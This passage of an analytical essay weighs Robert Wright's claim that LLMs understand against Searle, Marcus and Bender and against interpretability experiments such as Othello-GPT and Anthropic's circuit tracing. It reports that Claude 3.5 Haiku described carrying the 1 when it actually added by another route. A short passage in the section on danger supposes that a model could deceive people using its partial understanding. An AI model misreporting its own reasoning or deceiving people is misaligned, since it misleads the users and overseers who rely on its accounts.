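Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They described neural networks as devices that turn one vector into another, and thought an argument about rule-governed symbols therefore did not apply to them. Wright makes much the same point about LLMs 34 years later. The Churchlands also observed that no neuron in their brains understood English, although the whole brain did. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*,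 likewise finds the gym argument fallacious, because the players' ignorance does not show that the whole they make up is ignorant. By the Churchlands' count, a fair simulation of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths, so intuitions about a single gym are a poor guide to whether such a system would understand.

Their main objection was to the third axiom, which they thought assumed what Searle had to prove. They compared Searle to someone in the 1860s who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, while formal symbols have no physical powers of their own. He could read the symbols in the room as chess moves,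 a passer-by could read them as stock-market predictions, and nothing in the symbols would make either reading wrong.

An LLM's map somewhat weakens this last point. Many readings fit a handful of symbols equally well, but a chess reading of tens of thousands of words and all the relations among them would have to be absurdly contrived, while the ordinary reading lets a user ask about apples and get answers about apples. Searle could still say that the user chooses the reading. But that makes the third axiom very hard to test, and he did call it true by definition "at one level". Wright's complaint that requiring consciousness makes a view immune to counterargument also applies here.

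Wright is wrong if he means that Searle's argument covers only rule-based AI. LLMs run on ordinary digital computers, so they fall under the first axiom as Searle intended it. Wright's map does challenge the third axiom, because it seems to show formal operations producing something that works like meaning.

Eric Holloway made the point about computers against Wright in Mind Matters' *Tech Hype Watch* (2024). The Discovery Institute, an organisation best known for promoting intelligent design, publishes the site. Holloway compares an LLM to a librarian in Searle's room who now looks up ones and zeros instead of Chinese characters. The lookup is more complicated, but the librarian is still applying rules to symbols. This is Searle's own position, but Holloway adds that no future computer could escape the argument, because under the Church–Turing thesis everything physical can be reduced to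 computation.

The standard thesis is narrower and concerns only which functions a person or machine can calculate by a step-by-step procedure. Holloway's stronger version also creates a problem for him. If everything physical reduces to computation, and computation can't produce understanding, then the brain, being physical, can't produce it either. Holloway would have to place human understanding outside the physical world, whereas Searle thought that brains caused it by ordinary biological means.

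### Labels and experience

Several readers of Wright's 2024 essay thought his argument depended on his choice of words. In the comments at NonZero, one wrote that calling the map "semantic" was "just labeling", and that "a set of statistical patterns in the training data" would describe it equally well. This reader also thought it mattered that an LLM is a step removed from human understanding. People write certain sentences because they understand things, and the LLM then analyses those sentences, so it may pick up the results of understanding without the understanding itself.

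Another reader made a similar complaint, and Wright answered by restating his claim narrowly. He said that Searle had made representing symbols semantically a condition of understanding, and that LLMs have a way to do this. By Wright's own definition, such a system is one element of understanding. When a reader asked what "functionally comparable" could mean, Wright replied that the map was his example.

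The readers are right that the name proves nothing. But "statistical pattern" and "representation of meaning" can both correctly describe the same numbers, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is both a length and a record of the temperature. The disagreement is about what information the numbers contain and whether the model uses it. Researchers can investigate that by changing the numbers and seeing whether the output changes as it should if they represent that meaning. Wright's essay mentions such work only briefly, so it supports his first use of "semantic", for how the map is arranged, better than his second, for what the map does.

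Another objection is that understanding is a kind of experience. If it weren't, one reader wrote, people could say that a thermostat understands when to turn on the heat, or that a gun understands how to fire. Wright replied that he and the reader defined the word differently, and that the reader's definition made it pointless to discuss whether AIs understand. Elsewhere in the comments, he said there was around a 50 percent chance that consciousness can exist in something other than a biological brain, and that he found it hard to imagine LLMs being sentient.

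His definition does exclude the thermostat, which has nothing like the brain's system for connecting words to meanings. The objection still has serious defenders. Harnad thinks that even a robot with properly grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding, and Searle's later work ties understanding to consciousness. The encyclopedia gives a case that suggests otherwise. Suppose someone hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?", has the conscious experience of hearing a question about 10 and 14, and correctly answers 12. If that person has understood the question, the understanding can't consist of that experience.

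The reader who brought up the thermostat eventually conceded that Wright's narrow claim might be correct, but found it "pretty ephemeral" without experience. That fairly describes the remaining disagreement. Wright has defined a question that evidence can answer, but some of his readers wanted to know whether the models have experience.

### Marcus and unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus objected to models that only associate text with text, which he compared to a "giant spreadsheet". His objection does not depend on consciousness or on what programs can do in principle. According to *Verbal parity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Marcus, unlike Searle, allowed in 2022 that some AI could be sentient. When Wright debated Marcus in February 2024, they argued over the "semantics" of semantic space, then spent about nine minutes on whether an LLM's representations map onto the real world.

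Readers who had heard the debate complained that Wright's essay, published nine days later, dealt with only one of Marcus's counterexamples. They said such cases matter because a system that understands and a system that has learned patterns in similar text may give the same answer to a familiar question, but should give different answers to an unfamiliar one. For example, multiplying long numbers takes the same method as multiplying short ones, so a person who understands the method can do both, though with more chance of a slip on the long ones. A system that depends on having seen similar problems will do worse with long numbers, because people write down fewer problems that use them.

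Another reader objected that doing one thing well and another badly doesn't show that LLMs do the first in a completely different way from people. People would also struggle to multiply long numbers if they had to write every step in a single line and could never go back to correct mistakes.

Wright gave his own answer in May 2023, after a reader posted a conversation in which ChatGPT listed "many", "this" and "exist" among the nouns in a sentence. He replied that LLMs obviously make weird mistakes, but that his claim was about what happens inside them when they answer well, which in his experience GPT-4 did about 98 percent of the time. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that LLMs have *some* elements of understanding, since a system can have one element and lack another. But Wright also needs to say which failures would be evidence that a model lacks a particular element. Otherwise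 he can attribute any mistake to some other element that the model hasn't yet developed.

Marcus's side also has a problem, because the readers' examples came from the models of 2023 and early 2024, and newer models have overcome many of those failures. One reader asked whether the sceptics would give up if GPT-5 fixed all of Marcus's examples. If the failures were evidence that models lack understanding, their disappearance should be some evidence that models have gained it, unless companies merely added the missing cases to the training data. In his newsletter in 2025, Marcus still argued that LLMs make errors because they lack stable models of the world that they can keep up to date.

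Marcus also thinks that better AI will need a different design. In a passage of the debate that Benzon transcribed on his blog, Marcus calls AI the most intellectually narrow field he has seen and says about 95 percent of its people use the transformer. He predicts that by 2030 they will wish they had tried other approaches sooner. So he agrees with Wright that machines might come to understand, but disagrees about whether large language models have begun to.

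### Understanding and danger

Wright cares about the parrot label partly because he thinks it makes people complacent. When a reader of the 2023 essay asked what he had against "fancy auto-complete", he replied that the phrase doesn't convey how sophisticated the models' inner workings are, so people underestimate "their potential power". In *The God Test*, he calls for slowing AI down and for countries to cooperate on it.

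Bender points to a different danger, which comes from people believing that the models understand. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that the phrase "stochastic parrots" was meant to make it vivid that the systems don't understand. In *Language, meaning, human connection and the AI hype*, an interview with Hammond-Errey, she discussed the risks of treating the systems as human while synthetic text spreads through journalism, leadership and collective decision-making. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna also debated parrots, Chinese Rooms and understanding with Wright in *The Case Against AI*, a episode of his podcast that covered their book *The AI Con*. According to the episode's list of topics, she thinks AI won't take people's jobs but will make them worse.

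Marcus doubts that LLMs understand, but he still wants more caution. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and warned the US Senate about systems that are powerful, unreliable and hard to control. He and Wright can therefore support similar policies for different reasons. A system can do harm by misreading a situation it doesn't understand, or by using its partial understanding, in Wright's sense, to deceive people skilfully.

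The Finite Ape reviewer agrees with Wright that LLMs learn the meanings of words but rejects his alarm. The reviewer thinks Wright makes AI seem more mysterious and frightening than it is by presenting the results of deliberate engineering as discoveries by the machines. Knowing why engineers expected a network to learn word meanings makes that result less mysterious, but it doesn't reveal everything else the network has learned.

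## What experiments on language models show

Wright's argument depends on LLMs containing representations of meaning and using them. Researchers have tested this by altering networks' internal activity. They have also tested models on the kinds of unfamiliar problems that Marcus and other skeptics expected them to fail.

### A game board inside a network

The best-known early experiment used a board game instead of language. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move in games of Othello. Players of Othello take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of moves, with no information about the board or the rules.

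Training cut the share of illegal moves among the network's top predictions from 93.29 percent to 0.01 percent. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, and it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time in games it had never seen.

The legal moves in Othello depend on where the discs are, so Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a given fact from that activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares, or about one per board, while the same kind of probe misclassified 26.2 percent when applied to an untrained network.

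A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity partway through its calculation so that the probe read one square differently, then let the calculation finish. The predicted moves fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't recalling those positions from its training.

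One weakness was that the simplest probes did badly, and a more flexible probe might reconstruct part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by showing that simple probes can read the board well if they describe each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

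Othello-GPT was trained only on form, in Bender's sense, and still built a working model of the game that produced it. This refutes the claim that learning to predict symbols can yield only a record of which symbols follow which. It doesn't show that the symbols mean anything to the network, and Othello is fully governed by rules and tiny compared with the world people write about.

### Editing concepts in a chatbot

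Anthropic ran similar experiments on one of its own commercial chatbots, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the chatbot. The second network has 30 million "features", many of which become active on text about one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activated which others to form a hypothesis about how the chatbot reached an answer. They then tested the hypothesis by altering the corresponding activity in the chatbot itself.

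When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model wasn't only recalling an answer memorised from similar sentences. It was reasoning in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while also using a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

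Another experiment comes closer to Wright's idea of a map of meaning. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English sentence. In each language, the model gave a word for the opposite of "hot". A system that only tracked which words tend to follow which would not be expected to share these features between languages, especially languages written in different scripts.

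The model also planned rhymes. Its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". In tests on 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different final word, and the model ended the new line with that word 70 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

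These experiments are the best direct support for the fourth step of Wright's argument, that an LLM uses its map to produce its output. But they were selected because they succeeded. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What single neurons contribute

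Lindsey and colleagues worked with features because a single neuron in an LLM often responds to several unrelated things. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offered the working hypothesis that people can understand most neurons one at a time. Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from the same company, Goodfire.

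Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. An active neuron pushes the vector for the current word in one fixed direction, so studying what it adds is a way to study what the directions on Wright's map mean. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

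One of their examples also fits the sceptics' view, because it shows that a neuron can have one clear function without representing a meaning. A neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 promotes "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The two have nothing in common except the name, which is a piece of form.

A model's whole answer can be hard to explain even when its neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each word or word fragment to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

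### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a transformer trained to predict the motion of planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

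Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately. Newton went further by finding a law that explained them and applied to much else:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned something like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little more, this time to predict forces. They then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were all different and all nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

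Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force law was wrong too. This makes it less likely that the first network failed only because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so that predicting the path hardly requires the mass.

The sceptics can infer that excellent prediction, of text as much as of planets, doesn't prove that a network has a model of the underlying world. Wright can fairly answer that the network learned what its task required, as Hinton's did with the family trees. But that answer weakens his case, because if training on text works the same way, an LLM may write well about a subject without having learned what makes its statements true.

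Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose LLMs, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text would have included Newton's law. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, with no hint that these were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now more than a year old.

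The same study qualifies the Othello result. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, and the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks seemed to have learned only as much about the board as their original task required. Learning to predict moves still helped with other questions about the board. A transformer with that training could tell which colour had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch.

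### Tom Cruise's mother

Wright's 2024 essay discusses one of Marcus's examples, in which a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. The example comes from *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, then asked it to name the child of each parent it had identified correctly. They also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and asked about them in both directions.

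| Test | Same direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, child to parent and back | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-3, invented facts with the description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3, invented facts with the name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Readers at NonZero pointed out that people have similar trouble. Someone who can name a state from its capital may find it harder to name the capital from the state. Another reader found that Google's Gemini would name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son only after being told that he was a famous film star, which suggests that caution about private individuals explains part of the result. Berglund and colleagues raised the same possibility for GPT-4, but they also found the gap in Llama models that had not been trained to be cautious in this way. The results with invented facts are also harder to explain. GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random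 one, whereas a person who had learned the fact that well would at least find the name familiar.

The result shows a limit of Wright's map. Distance on a map is the same in both directions, so if closeness were all that linked Cruise to his mother, a model should find either from the other. The models evidently store many facts in a form that works in only one direction. They can apply the rule that if A is B, then B is A when the fact appears in the prompt, but they fail to apply it to facts they learned in training.

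Later work suggests that the reversal curse comes from how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A new way of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed facts. The Cruise example is no longer a useful test, because so many people have written about it that newer models have probably seen the fact in both directions.

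### Long sums and missing elephants

Marcus's example of long multiplication suggested that models had not learned the method. Lindsey and colleagues found something between a general method and memorised answers when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used a memorised table to work out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in unrelated contexts. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, they helped the model predict the year 1995.

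This method is general, since it works on sums the model has never seen, but it isn't the one people learn at school. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. The model had learned to explain addition differently from how it adds, so its explanations are poor evidence of what it understands.

Current models can work around the problem with long numbers by writing out their working or running a calculator program. Using a calculator shows nothing about whether the model itself understands multiplication, but writing out the working does answer the objection that a model has to produce its answer in a single pass. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

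In the elephant example, a user asked for a picture with no elephants and got one with an elephant. A reader at NonZero thought this the most persuasive of Marcus's cases, but noted that the fault lay with DALL-E, the separate program that drew the pictures, not with GPT. In March 2025 OpenAI had ChatGPT's language model generate the pictures itself, and such requests began to work. The example showed that an image generator could mishandle the word "no", but it gives little evidence about whether the language model understood the word.

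### New mathematics and unfamiliar games

One of Wright's readers summed up Marcus's examples by saying that LLMs "run aground when taken outside the patterns from the training data". Results from 2026 contradict this as a general claim. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model can't have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had disproved the conjecture before.

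ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning through small interactive games that come without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup the model scored 70.3 percent. A sceptic can fairly ask how much of the perfect score depended on the setup, but even the lower score is far beyond what a system could get by repeating familiar answers.

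These results refute the prediction that LLMs would fail whenever a problem had no close match in their training text. They don't settle Marcus's complaint about reliability, since a model can solve a famous problem and still make errors elsewhere. His forecast that by 2030 researchers will regret relying on the transformer could still come true.

These results have no effect on a sceptic who defines understanding by grounding or experience. Mathematics challenges such a sceptic least, because a proof is a series of steps that anyone can check by formal rules. The man in Searle's Chinese room could write out the disproof of Erdős's conjecture from a long enough rule book and never learn that it was about points. Bender could add that the mathematicians who read it supplied the meaning. And no test score shows whether the system felt anything.

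### False beliefs

Wright's classroom scene was a single informal test of theory of mind. Psychologists test it with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue. For example, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. To pass, a child has to say that the character expects chocolate.

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such tasks to several generations of models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first GPT-3 solved about 40 percent, GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent and GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Wright cites this preprint, but the version Kosinski published in 2024 had stricter controls. A model passed a task only if it also answered correctly when the story was changed to make the character's belief true. Under these controls, GPT-4 solved 75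 percent, about the level of six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). The lower figure is better to use because a model that has merely learned to expect a mistaken character will pass the false-belief stories but fail the controls.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed that such changes can make a model fail. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character expected chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score, since a system with theory of mind probably wouldn't be misled by such a small change.

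Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag stories one detail at a time to find out why models got them wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that lacks this common sense about seeing might still reason correctly about beliefs if told what the character had seen. The distinction between these two abilities matters little in practice, because people usually have to work out what others believe from what those others can see.

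Recent reviews describe stronger results on a wider range of tests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* cites work in which GPT-4 matched or beat people on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-4 performed at human level on false beliefs and above it on irony. These scores make it hard to argue that LLMs can't do what the tests require, but they don't show how the models do it. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, notes that most of the work has used false-belief tests, the kind on which models did worse after Ullman's small changes. Wright's claim that the models represent other minds would get stronger support from an experiment modeled on the Othello-GPT one. Researchers would change the network's internal representation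 of a character's belief, and the claim would be supported if the model's prediction of what the character would do changed with it.
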